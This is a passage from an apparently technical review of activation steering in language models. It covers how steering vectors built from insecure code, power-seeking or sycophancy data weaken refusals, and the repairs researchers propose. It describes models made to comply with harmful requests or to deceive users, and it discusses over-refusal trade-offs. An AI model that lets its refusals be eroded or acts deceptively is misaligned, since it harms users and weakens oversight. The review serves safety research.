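| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6 / 4.3 | 21.7 / 32.7 | 57.5 / 62.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9 / 2.7 | 1.9 / 6.7 | 11.2 / 15.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2 / 4.3 | 0.6 / 8.0 | 20.5 / 34.0 |

Steering produced more harmful replies than fine-tuning in every model on both benchmarks. In Qwen3.5-27B, the increase appeared in all 16 categories of request, although the vectors came only from programming tasks. The steered models' harmful replies also fit the requests better because they contained less stray programming content than the fine-tuned models' replies.

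The data used to build the vector made the largest difference. When Cao and colleagues repeated the procedure with secure code in Qwen3.5-27B, the steered model gave no harmful replies on either benchmark, and almost every reply remained coherent. Vectors built from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports all raised the rate of harmful replies above that of the original model.

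As steering strength increased in Qwen3.5-27B, the rate of harmful replies on StrongREJECT rose from 0.3 per cent at the lowest strength tested to a peak of 37.4 per cent, then fell to zero at the highest. Only 4 of the 313 replies at the highest strength were coherent. A developer who recorded only the rate of harmful replies would see a reassuringly low rate both at the lowest strength, where the model still worked, and at the highest, where it was broken.

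Moving the block of four edited layers by one layer also changed the rate of harmful replies from 33.6 to 14.4 per cent. Some of this difference may be noise, because the setting that gave 33.6 per cent here gave 23.3 per cent in the main experiment, and the gap is unexplained. Cao and colleagues also tried vectors rebuilt from a limited number of components. The rate was zero with one component, reached 13.4 per cent with ten, and then levelled off. Vectors taken after longer fine-tuning appeared to do more harm, but the comparison doesn't isolate the length of training, because the learning rate also differed, as did other settings in some models.

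This is strong evidence that steering can cause severe collateral damage, but weaker evidence about the vectors that most developers would use. A vector computed as the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original includes everything that fine-tuning changed. Fine-tuning on insecure code had already made most of these models more harmful on unrelated requests, so the vector probably included that broader harm from the start. Cao and colleagues say their results don't make steering inherently unsafe, and the secure-code control supports them. Fine-tuning on the same data also causes the damage, so it isn't specific to linear directions, though steering made it worse in these tests.

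The measure is also narrower than the word "misalignment" suggests, because both benchmarks test only whether a model answers harmful requests. Earlier work on emergent misalignment, which Cao and colleagues cite, treats answering such requests as a separate matter, since a fine-tuned model can still refuse direct harmful requests while giving disturbing answers to open-ended questions. The figures in the table are best read as showing that models refuse fewer harmful requests across many subjects.

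Cao and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which vectors for harmless purposes, such as enforcing an output format, made a model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Researchers have reported that even random directions can weaken refusal. Random directions barely changed the behaviours that Ong and colleagues scored, but their study used only moderate strengths and measured different outcomes. Steering can also strengthen refusals, as it did in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Sceptics can fairly answer that developers still have a problem if they cannot predict which way refusals will move.

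### Whether a prompt would do as well

If steering is this unpredictable, a developer needs a reason to choose it over adding a sentence to the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and several kinds of fine-tuning, using 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The models had to answer ordinary instructions while working in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For prompting, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept. For steering, *AxBench* tried 14 strengths, chose the best one for each concept on half of the instructions, and tested it on the other half.

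A language model judged each reply on how well it included the concept (c), how relevant it was to the instruction (r) and how fluent it was (f), each from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. A method that ruins the reply by forcing the concept into every sentence therefore can't score well.

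Prompting averaged 0.894, the fine-tuning methods between 0.615 and 0.741, and difference-in-means steering 0.239. The gap between prompting and difference-in-means steering grew with model size. Prompting rose from about 0.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model to almost 1.1 in the 9-billion-parameter one, while difference-in-means steering stayed between 0.16 and 0.32. For every steering method, relevance to the instruction fell steadily as steering strength increased.

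Part of the poor result comes from the way researchers find the direction. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 method also steers along one vector, but learns it by training on examples of the desired text. It averaged 0.543, which closes nearly half the gap between difference-in-means steering and prompting. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into many features, each with its own direction, averaged only 0.165 in the same comparison. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders come close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a fine-tuning method, when a supervised procedure is used to choose and label the features. LoRA averaged 0.615 in Wu and colleagues' tests, so sparse autoencoders would still score below prompting.

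However, *AxBench* doesn't compare methods at settings where they express the concept equally strongly. A low overall score could mean that the concept hardly appeared, or that it appeared but the response became less relevant and fluent, and only the second would be collateral damage. The tasks also suit prompting, since many of the concepts are specific subjects that are easy to name in an instruction and harder to convey by adding the same vector at every token.

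*Beyond Multiple Choice*, by Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), allows a rough comparison of steering and prompting at equal effect. They used difference-in-means vectors to change the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries in thirteen Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They computed each vector from 100 pairs of texts and tested each setting on 250 articles or conversations. They also tested adding instructions to the prompt, such as a request for simple language. The table gives average scores for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on news articles.

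| Property | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for the property | Steering at strength 1 | Steering at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on a chosen topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Readability (lower is simpler) | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |

At strength 1, steering changed sentiment about as much as the prompt did. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, sentiment steering at strengths up to 1.5 left the summaries about as close to the reference summaries as before, and prompting had a negligible effect on quality. Sentiment steering may therefore reduce quality very little when it has about the same effect as the prompt. The comparison is approximate because the effects and the quality scores come from different models, and smaller models lost quality at lower strengths.

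The serious damage came at strengths where steering went well beyond what the prompt achieved. Above a strength of 2, quality fell substantially in every model. The models first invented facts that fitted the target. For example, a summary steered toward positive sentiment might describe a happy event that the article never mentioned. At still higher strengths, the text broke down into repeated words. Sentiment steering caused more invented facts than readability steering, presumably because a model can simplify its language without changing what it reports. Toxicity steering had little effect until the text was already collapsing, so it had no useful setting.

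Braun and colleagues also found that steering one property mostly didn't change the others. Steering Qwen3-32B toward toxicity made its summaries more negative, but steering it toward negative sentiment didn't make them toxic. These results count against the sceptics, but the test covered only a few properties. Ong and colleagues' cross-effect matrix covers 67 behaviours and shows many more links. Braun and colleagues' results were also broadly consistent across the three model families, unlike those of Da Silva and colleagues.

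Steering did much worse than prompting in *AxBench* but was competitive with it on summaries, probably because the targets differed. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering suits broad properties of a whole text, such as style and sentiment, but can't replace prompting for complex, specific instructions. In both works, prompting compares better with steering as models get larger. Steering controlled the smaller models better than prompting did, but the two were about equal in the larger ones. Neither work tested models as capable as those that the large developers now deploy, and if the trend continues, prompting should compare even better in those models.

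Developers can also combine an instruction with steering. In Gemma 3 12B, an instruction plus steering at strength 0.5 shifted average sentiment to about 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for a similar shift. Since side effects grow with strength, Braun and colleagues consider this combination the best compromise they found. At strengths above 1, however, it harmed the text more than steering alone did. The researchers also tried leaving out the steering vector at tokens where the activations already lay beyond the average positive example. In Gemma 3 4B, this reduced the damage to the text but also weakened the control.

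Some uses of steering have no obvious equivalent in a prompt. Anthropic's researchers, for example, steered against test awareness. They could hardly have done this by telling the model to ignore the possibility of a test, because the instruction would bring up the subject they wanted to suppress. The sceptics' comparison with prompting therefore applies mainly to developers who want to change a model's style, tone or subject matter.

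### Side effects of prompts

Defenders of steering can reply that prompts also have side effects. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, measured these for twelve style words common in chatbot research, including "concise", "friendly" and "expert". They asked Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini to reply to the opening message of a conversation, with and without a request for one of the styles. A language model then judged which reply showed each of the twelve qualities more strongly. If the styled reply wins 50 per cent of the time on a quality, the request made no difference to that quality.

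When the researchers asked models to be concise, the replies won only 25.6 per cent of the comparisons on expertise and 23.2 per cent on helpfulness. The effects were often asymmetric. Asking for expertise made replies seem more efficient, with a win rate of 66 per cent, but asking for efficiency made them seem less expert. These qualities are therefore linked even when nobody edits the activations. The links may come from the model's training data, the judge's associations, or the fact that a short answer has less room to show knowledge.

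*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Prompts that gave a model an expert role made its answers show deeper expertise but made them less clear and direct. The change was hard to see when an evaluation combined these qualities into one score, because the gain and the loss partly cancelled out.

Prompts also cause overlap between traits, so a fair test of steering has to count the side effects of the prompt that would replace it. Cho and colleagues ran a similar test. They took five cases in which a style request had suppressed another quality in Llama-3-8B or Qwen3-8B. To restore that quality, they either named it in the prompt as well or kept the original prompt and added a steering vector for it, at the layer that had worked best on separate validation data.

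Asking for both concision and expertise raised the win rate for expertise from 28 to 71 per cent but lowered the rate for concision from 81 to 48 per cent. Steering did worse on both, raising expertise to 66 per cent and lowering concision to 37 per cent. Prompting restored the suppressed quality at least slightly better than steering in all five cases, and it kept more of the requested style in four of them. Several of the differences are small, the replies were short and came from synthetic conversations, and the only judge was a language model. Cho and colleagues also tested only a simple form of steering, so a reshaped or better-timed vector might do less harm.

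## The case that side effects can be engineered away

Researchers who treat side effects as an engineering problem accept much of the sceptics' evidence. They agree that adding a difference in means to every token causes damage, and they don't expect tuning the strength to prevent all of it. They attribute the damage to this particular edit. A difference in means is easy to compute, but it is rarely the least harmful vector that produces the target behaviour, and a developer doesn't have to apply it to every input.

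Their remedies change the shape of the edit, remove the part of the vector that causes a known harm, or restrict steering to the moments that need it. Depending on the remedy, the developer must first specify text that represents the model's normal work, prompts that reveal the harm, or a test for when to steer. Much of the disagreement about the remedies is over whether developers can do this well enough.

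### Weighting the edit by what the model uses

Adding a multiple of v is the shortest move that changes the component along v by a given amount. It is the best move if shifts of equal size do equal harm in every direction. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that the harm depends on the direction, because a language model's features cluster in some directions and leave others little used. A longer move that avoids the crowded directions may therefore do less harm.

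Their method, COAST, puts a number on the disturbance. Let h be the original activation vector, x the steered one, and f the direction of some other feature. Steering changes the reading along f by f·(x − h). Squaring that change and averaging it over all the other features gives

cost = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ records how heavily the model uses each direction and each combination of directions. COAST looks for the x that minimizes the objective while having a chosen cosine with v and the same length as h.

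The calculation is easier without the condition on length. Write δ for the edit x − h, and require it to raise the component along v by c. The cheapest edit is then

δ = cΣ⁻¹v / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ. Take a space with two dimensions, v = (1, 0), c = 1 and

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

The 0.8 means the two components tend to be large together, with the same sign. Ordinary steering adds (1, 0), which has a penalty of 1. The formula gives (1, −0.8) instead, which has a penalty of 1 − 1.28 + 0.64 = 0.36. Both edits raise the component along v by 1, but the weighted edit's penalty is 64 per cent lower.

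The improvement comes from the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), which the model uses most. Ordinary steering changes the reading along that diagonal by 0.71, while the weighted edit changes it by only 0.14. Along the other diagonal, (0.71, −0.71), the weighted edit causes a larger change than ordinary steering, 1.27 instead of 0.71. The total disturbance, weighted by use, still falls because the model uses this second direction much less. COAST therefore moves some of the disturbance to directions that are unimportant according to Σ, and its safety depends on whether they really are unimportant.

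Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from activations. They run 100,000 tokens of web text from the C4 dataset through the model, scale each activation vector h to length 1, and average the products hhᵀ. They also considered taking the features from sparse autoencoders, but this would require a good autoencoder for every edited layer, and their simple version of it would not account for features that tend to occur together.

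With the condition on length restored, there is no such simple formula. COAST starts from the norm-preserving rotation described earlier, which already has the right length and the right cosine with v. It then moves to a vector with a lower objective value that still meets both conditions. In two dimensions at most two vectors meet them, but in a model with thousands of dimensions many do. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a continuous version of this search finds the vector that minimizes the objective. In their experiments they take a single step, which they found was enough.

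COAST was tested on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The steering was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, and its success was the share of those requests they answered. Damage was measured by accuracy on shortened versions of six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths, with 100 questions each. At equal steering success, COAST kept accuracy up to 20 points higher than ordinary addition did. It slowed text generation by 0.9 to 4.0 per cent compared with no steering, and it requires storing a large matrix for every place where the edit applies.

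The comparison with plain rotation is much closer. The table gives averages over all the strengths tested.

| Model | Steering success, rotation → COAST | Accuracy, rotation → COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% → 54.8% | 60.1% → 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% → 52.1% | 66.0% → 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% → 19.5% | 71.9% → 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% → 6.9% | 71.4% → 71.4% |

Rotation ignores Σ, so these small and mixed differences suggest that Σ contributes little to the 20-point gain. Most of the gain probably comes from two features that rotation and COAST share. Both keep the activation's length, and Nguyen and colleagues also set both to make smaller corrections on tokens that barely express the concept. When Aparin and Gaintseva compared methods at equal angles, restoring the length often made the output worse, so the smaller corrections on those tokens may matter more, though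 no experiment has separated the two effects.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether their cost predicts damage. In Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between cost and accuracy was below −0.9 on all six tests. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison included many different steering strengths. Stronger steering raises the cost and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of an edit's size would correlate strongly with accuracy. A better test would compare edits of equal strength but different cost, to see whether the lower-cost edit does less harm. The near tie with rotation suggests that any such difference is small in these models.

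A more serious worry is that COAST may fail to protect rare features. A feature's weight in Σ depends on the average square of its strength in the reference text. A feature that reaches strength 1 on every token gets a weight of 1. If it reaches strength 1 on only one token in 10,000, it gets a weight of 0.0001, and a sample of 100,000 tokens contains it only about ten times. Features that mark a request as dangerous, or a user as suicidal, may well be this rare in web text. COAST would then put little penalty on disturbing them, and it could even shift disturbance toward them, as it did toward the little-used diagonal in the example.

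Nguyen and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate Σ from other text or give chosen features extra weight, so one possible remedy is to add dangerous requests and conversations with users in crisis to the sample. They did not test this. Their experiments also could not have shown accidental harm to refusals, because they were changing refusals on purpose. Their evidence that COAST limits damage is therefore only about how selective it is in general.

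### Removing the part of a vector that weakens refusals

A developer who knows which side effect to expect can target it directly. If a steering vector weakens refusals because it overlaps with the refusal direction, the developer can subtract the overlapping part before using the vector. Li, Kasneci and three colleagues proposed this repair earlier in 2026, but it did not fully restore the model's refusals. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) explains the failure by citing evidence that refusal depends on several directions. A particular steering vector may disturb a different one from the standard refusal direction.

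Their solution, constrained ablation, searches for the direction to remove. It replaces the steering vector v with

v* = v − (r·v)r

and rescales the result to the length of v. The vector r has length 1, and the search finds a separate r for each steering vector. Ablation usually edits the model's activations, but here it edits only the steering vector. Once the search is over, steering with v* takes no more computation than steering with v.

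The search uses three losses, which measure how badly a candidate vector performs. The safety loss compares the steered model with the original on harmful requests. For the first four tokens of the reply, it applies the KL formula given earlier, but sums only over words typical of refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". If the original model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.6 and steering lowers it to 0.3, the word adds 0.42 to the loss. If steering raises it to 0.8, the word adds −0.17. Unlike a full KL divergence, this partial sum can be negative, so a vector can lower its loss by making refusals more likely than they were originally.

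The effect loss preserves the target behaviour. On prompts that elicit the behaviour, it measures the full KL divergence, over 16 tokens, between the model steered with v* and the model steered with v. The false-refusal loss measures how much more likely refusal words are in the model steered with v* than in the original model, on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

Li and Kasneci minimise the safety loss under two constraints. The effect loss must stay below a small tolerance, 0.003 or 0.005 depending on the model, and the false-refusal loss must not rise above zero. Each constraint has a penalty whose weight grows while the candidate violates the constraint and shrinks while it satisfies it, so the developer doesn't have to decide in advance how to weigh safety against the target behaviour.

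They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking, and confidence in the model's own abilities as a text model. They chose these behaviours because steering changes them most reliably. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that drew an unsafe response at strength 1. The mean covers all three behaviours and seven test conditions, one with plain requests and six with jailbreak attacks. The worst case is the highest rate for any combination of behaviour and condition.

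| Model | Original model, mean / worst | Steering, mean / worst | Refusal direction removed from the vector, mean / worst | Constrained ablation, mean / worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 / 43.5 | 35.0 / 63.5 | 33.6 / 61.4 | 15.7 / 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 / 20.6 | 26.8 / 59.5 | 18.8 / 35.9 | 7.5 / 20.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 / 4.7 | 12.5 / 51.2 | 10.8 / 51.4 | 2.3 / 8.3 |

Removing the refusal direction undid about 13 per cent of the average damage in Qwen2.5-7B, 15 per cent in Llama and 45 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B. It did not improve the worst case in Llama. Constrained ablation brought the mean below the original model's mean in both Qwen models and to within a point of the original in Llama. The search had used three of the six kinds of attack, and the improvement also appeared on the other three.

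The new vectors mostly preserved the target behaviour. Averaged over steering in both directions, they kept 105 per cent of the original effect in Qwen2.5-7B, 113 per cent in Llama and 88 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B. The method also worked on a vector with no obvious link to safety. In Qwen2.5-7B, a vector that made answers shorter raised the average rate of unsafe responses by 8.0 points. After constrained ablation, the rate was 12.3 points below the original model's, and the answers were as short as with the original vector.

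Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is separable from the useful part. Their results support the practical claim better than they support this explanation, because the formula can also add something the original vector lacked. Suppose the steering vector is v = (1, 0), where the second component represents a push toward refusal. Removing the direction r = (0.6, −0.8) by subtracting (r·v)r leaves (0.64, 0.48), and rescaling to the original length gives (0.8, 0.6). The new vector pushes toward refusal, although v had no such push to remove. A suitable r can turn v into any vector of the same length at less than 90 degrees to it.

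An added push of this kind might explain why the Qwen models became safer than they were before steering. It can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B also became safer when the researchers steered in the opposite direction, which would reverse the push. Most developers would welcome the drop from 24.5 to 15.7 per cent, but it is still an unplanned change, because a perfectly selective edit would have left the rate where it was.

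Both constraints were essential. Li and Kasneci removed them in turn for the corrigibility vector in Llama. The changes below are measured at strength 1, relative to the original model, and the target behaviour is scored from 0 to 10.

| Version | Unsafe responses | Target behaviour | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original steering vector | +18.4 points | +1.68 | −1.8 points |
| Full method | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
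| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| No limit on lost effect | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither limit | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Without either limit, the search found a vector that made the model refuse about half of the harmless prompts, and a developer who measured only unsafe responses would have ranked that vector first.

With both limits in place, false refusals rose only slightly. On ordinary instructions, the new vectors produced at most half a point more of them than the old ones. On 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from XSTest, the largest increase over the old vector was 4.2 points, in Llama. Some of that increase was a lost benefit, since the original corrigibility vector had cut Llama's false refusals on these prompts by 5.6 points and the new one cut them by only 1.8. Justified and needless refusals seem to share part of their representation, so a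 repair that strengthens justified refusals tends to bring back some needless ones.

The developer also has to choose how much of the target behaviour to give up. For the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-14B, the strictest setting gave the best trade-off. Ordinary steering raised unsafe responses by 9.9 points and the behaviour score by 1.64. With a tolerance of 0.001 on the lost effect, unsafe responses fell to 2.7 points below the original model's, and the behaviour score still rose by 1.52. Loosening the tolerance to 0.01 lowered unsafe responses by only another 1.3 points and reduced the rise in the behaviour score to 0.65.

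The search used strengths of 0.5 for the smaller models and 0.25 for Qwen2.5-14B, in both directions, and the repair weakens at strengths far from these. Averaged over the three behaviours, no attack raised the rate of unsafe responses more than 4.6 points above the original model's, even at strength 1.5. But at that strength, the repaired corrigibility vector in Llama still raised the rate by up to 12.5 points. This is well below the 47.2 points for the unrepaired vector under the same attack, but the setting is still not safe. The search is also not guaranteed to find the best r or to satisfy the constraints exactly.

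Each vector needs its own search, which took about 90 minutes on one high-end GPU for the two smaller models and about two hours for the larger one. Li and Kasneci tried to avoid a new search by averaging the directions they had found for three behaviours and removing the average from a sycophancy vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, the original sycophancy vector raised the rate of unsafe responses by 10.6 points. Removing the average reduced that increase to 4.7 points, while a separate search brought the rate 5.5 points below the original model's. The harmful components of different vectors are therefore related but not interchangeable.

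More fundamentally, constrained ablation protects only what its losses measure. At strength 1, the original vectors lowered Llama's score on the GSM8K maths problems by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and the new vectors by 6.2 to 7.2. The search had no loss for maths, so the damage remained. A developer could add one for maths and another for factual recall, but the many links that Ong and colleagues found between behaviours suggest that many more would be needed. Each added constraint leaves fewer vectors that qualify, and nobody has shown how many constraints a single vector can satisfy.

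### Steering only when a test calls for it

Conditional steering leaves the vector alone and limits how often the model receives it. The simplest version multiplies the edit by a switch, or gate:

h′ = h + gαv

The gate g is 1 when a test indicates that steering is needed and 0 otherwise. When g is 0, the activations are identical to the original model's, so there is no side effect. Constant steering can't achieve this at any useful strength.

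Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues proposed a gate of this kind in *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024). They reasoned that most requests to a deployed model are harmless, so a defence against misuse should act only on the rare requests that aren't. A classifier marks potentially problematic inputs, and the developer steers the model only on those.

How much damage this prevents depends on the classifier's errors and on how rare the problem is. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 requests are dangerous, and that the classifier catches 90 per cent of these but also marks 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The developer steers 90 dangerous requests and 4,995 harmless ones, so about 98 per cent of the steered requests are harmless. The average quality of replies hardly changes, because 95 per cent of harmless requests are not steered, but the users who sent the other 5 per cent get the full side effect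 of the vector.

The classifier also misses ten dangerous requests, and the model answers them as it would without the defence. A disguise that gets a dangerous request past the model may also get it past the classifier. Goyal and Daumé's question about robust selectivity therefore applies to the classifier as much as to the vector.

Stickland and colleagues made false alarms less harmful by fine-tuning the model before steering it. They trained it on harmless inputs while adding steering vectors at random strengths, and penalised the KL divergence between the steered output and the original model's output. The model learns to write normally on harmless inputs despite the vector. They left the vector out of some training batches to preserve the model's unsteered performance. *Steering Without Side Effects* acknowledges that the training could in theory make the model insensitive to steering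 altogether.

Their best method prevented 44 per cent of jailbreak attacks compared with the original Llama-2-chat-7B, while helpfulness on harmless requests stayed almost the same. This is moderate protection for a small model from 2023. The method also loses one of steering's main advantages because it requires changing the weights, although a developer needs to do the training only once for a whole family of vectors.

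By 2026, researchers were applying the gate to each token separately instead of to the whole input. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, trying to restore honesty and compassion in models given system prompts to deceive or dismiss the user. They trained a probe on honest and dishonest answers from the same model, then used its weights as the steering direction v and its decision boundary as the gate's threshold m. They left a token alone if its component along v was at or above m.

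For tokens below the threshold, they tried two corrections. One moves the component to a fixed target s, typical of honest answers:

h′ = h + (s − v·h)v

The other reflects the component across the threshold, with a strength α that gives a full reflection at 1:

h′ = h + 2α(m − v·h)v

At α = 0.5, the reflection moves the component to m, which is the same as capping with a floor at m. Capping is therefore a form of conditional steering. The table shows the effect of each correction with m = 2 and s = 5.

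| Component along v before the edit | Moved to the target | Reflected (α = 1) | Capped with a floor at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 1.9 | 5 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The token in the middle row is just on the wrong side of the threshold. Moving it to the target shifts it by 3.1, while reflection shifts it by 0.2. If the threshold is slightly misplaced, the target method makes large edits to tokens that needed none, and reflection makes small ones.

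The experiments support this. Herbster and colleagues compared both methods with a constant push, using MMLU and two tests of conversational quality, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. All three interventions restored much of the honesty and compassion. In Llama, the constant push lowered all three test scores even at its best setting. Reflection preserved abilities best. The target method did nearly as well, except that it damaged Llama's general performance when steering toward honesty. This happened because ordinary tokens from the test questions lay near or below the gate's honesty threshold in Llama, so the method corrected text that had nothing to do with lying.

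A probe trained to separate honest from dishonest answers won't necessarily place neutral text on the honest side. Herbster and colleagues fitted the threshold to 50 scenarios, each with one honest and one dishonest answer, and arithmetic questions belong to neither group. A developer can check for this before steering by running ordinary prompts through the model and counting how many tokens fall below the threshold.

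Reflection, the gentler correction, improved honesty less than the target method did. On MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, reflection raised Llama's score from 53.6 to 75.5 per cent, while the target method raised it to 81.2. Gating also helped in longer conversations. A constant push made the model repeat itself more within and across turns, and under compassion steering its text became less coherent over ten turns. With both gated methods the text stayed coherent, and reflection led to the least repetition. The researchers did not test refusals, which they leave to future work, and they note that Siu and colleagues found substantial entanglement in other steering methods.

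*GAPS* (2026) narrows the edit further by choosing which dimensions of the activation to steer at each step of generation. It uses two gates. The first excludes dimensions that don't carry reliable information about the concept. The second permits an edit only if the unwanted concept explains a dimension's current value better than the wanted one does. With both gates, toxicity in Gemma-3 fell from 6.52 to 0.48 per cent at a matched loss of capability. Most of the gain came from the second gate, so knowing when a concept is active was more useful than knowing where the model can represent it.

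That comparison of explanations assumes that the unwanted and wanted concepts are equally likely beforehand. Suppose a value is four times as likely under toxic text as under harmless text. If toxic and harmless text are equally common, the probability that the text is toxic is 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent, and the gate opens. If only 1 per cent of text is toxic, the probability falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.99), or about 4 per cent, and the gate should stay shut. *GAPS* recommends a lower prior probability for the unwanted concept when use is mostly harmless and a higher one where attacks are likely, but does not test this choice systematically. A developer who tunes the gate on a balanced dataset and then deploys it among ordinary users should expect too many edits.

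The harm from such errors seems to grow with their number, at least in one direct test. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) studies speech models that listen while they talk. Its method adds a vector when a user interrupts, to help the model respond. To imitate a faulty detector, the researchers added the vector at random moments while the model was answering questions without interruption. The answers, rated from 1 to 5 by a language model, got gradually worse as false triggers became more frequent, but occasional ones did little harm. However, this vector made the model attend to a speaker, and a vector that affects refusals could do serious harm in a single wrong reply.

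Even an accurate gate may test for the wrong thing. Herbster and colleagues tested honesty steering in a version of Among Us, a game in which impostors win by lying to their crewmates. When they steered only the impostors, the crewmates' share of wins rose from 49 per cent to 95 per cent with the target method and to 80 per cent with reflection. They count this as a success because the direction worked on deception that no malicious prompt had requested. But a user who had asked the model to play the game would call the same change collateral damage. The gate measures whether the model is being dishonest. To avoid this side effect, it would also have to measure whether the user wants honesty, which a threshold on the honesty direction can't do.

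## Whether side effects can be predicted before a direction is used

Constrained ablation, like most targeted repairs, works only if the developer already knows which side effect to look for. Measuring many behaviours instead is slow. When Ong and colleagues measured how steering changes 67 behaviours, they needed about 128,000 replies per model and, by their own estimate, roughly 200 hours of GPU time. A developer who could predict side effects from the unsteered model would know what to test first, and might reject a bad direction without using it.

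The usual way to predict side effects is to compute the cosine between two directions. The overlap formula seems to justify this, since a vector at right angles to the refusal direction should not affect refusals. Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether such a vector affects them.

### Cosine with the refusal direction

The best evidence that cosine similarity can predict side effects comes from *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* by Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), who proposed subtracting the refusal direction from a steering vector. They used Panickssery and colleagues' method to compute vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and openness, none explicitly about refusal. The models were Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5. They steered each model at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and counted unsafe responses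 to the harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark. They presented the requests plainly and inside two simple jailbreak templates, called A and B here.

They summarised each vector's effect on safety as

s = (unsafe rate at strength 1.5 − unsafe rate at strength −1.5) / 3

If the rate is 40 per cent at a strength of 1.5 and 10 per cent at −1.5, s is 10 percentage points per unit of strength. A straight line fitted for each model predicts s from the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction. The table gives R², the share of the variation in s that the line accounts for.

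| Model | Plain requests | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Vectors made the models safer when they pointed along the refusal direction and less safe when they pointed against it. The cosine with the refusal direction also predicted effects that are hard to guess from a behaviour's name. For example, steering toward coordination with other AI systems made the models refuse more harmful requests.

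The line fitted poorly only in Qwen2.5-3B with template A, possibly because steering changed the unsafe rate there by just 1.4 points on average, which left little variation to fit. But small effects may not be the whole reason, since the line fitted well for Llama on plain requests, where steering changed the rate by only 1.5 points.

Each regression line is fitted to only nine vectors, so a correlation of −0.93 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.99 to −0.70. The cosines also fell into two groups, one positive and one negative, so the regression partly compares two kinds of vector.

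The slope of the line also varied between models and prompts. With template A, a cosine lower by 0.1 predicted a rise of 3.7 points per unit of strength in Llama and 19.3 points in Qwen2.5-32B. In Qwen2.5-14B, the same difference in cosine predicted a rise of 18.1 points with template A but only 2.0 points on plain requests. A developer could therefore use cosine to rank the vectors within one of these models, but would have to steer the model to measure the size of the effects.

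Li and colleagues also tested whether the overlap causes the change in safety. They subtracted the refusal component from each vector, which reduced its cosine with the refusal direction to zero. The effect on unsafe responses shrank by about 15 to 25 per cent in the five larger models and 11 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B, so the overlap is not the whole cause. In Qwen2.5-14B with template A, the average change fell only from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

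A vector with zero cosine similarity to the refusal direction can therefore still change refusals a great deal. The cosine seems to predict well mainly because vectors that overlap with the refusal direction also affect refusals in other ways. Refusal may depend on several directions, and Li and colleagues also suggest that later layers may rebuild the removed component.

### The cross-effect matrix

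Ong and colleagues studied 67 behaviours rather than refusal alone, covering general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, they computed a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts. They kept only the vectors that changed their intended behaviour, which left 52 in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. They still measured how these vectors changed the behaviours whose own vectors had failed.

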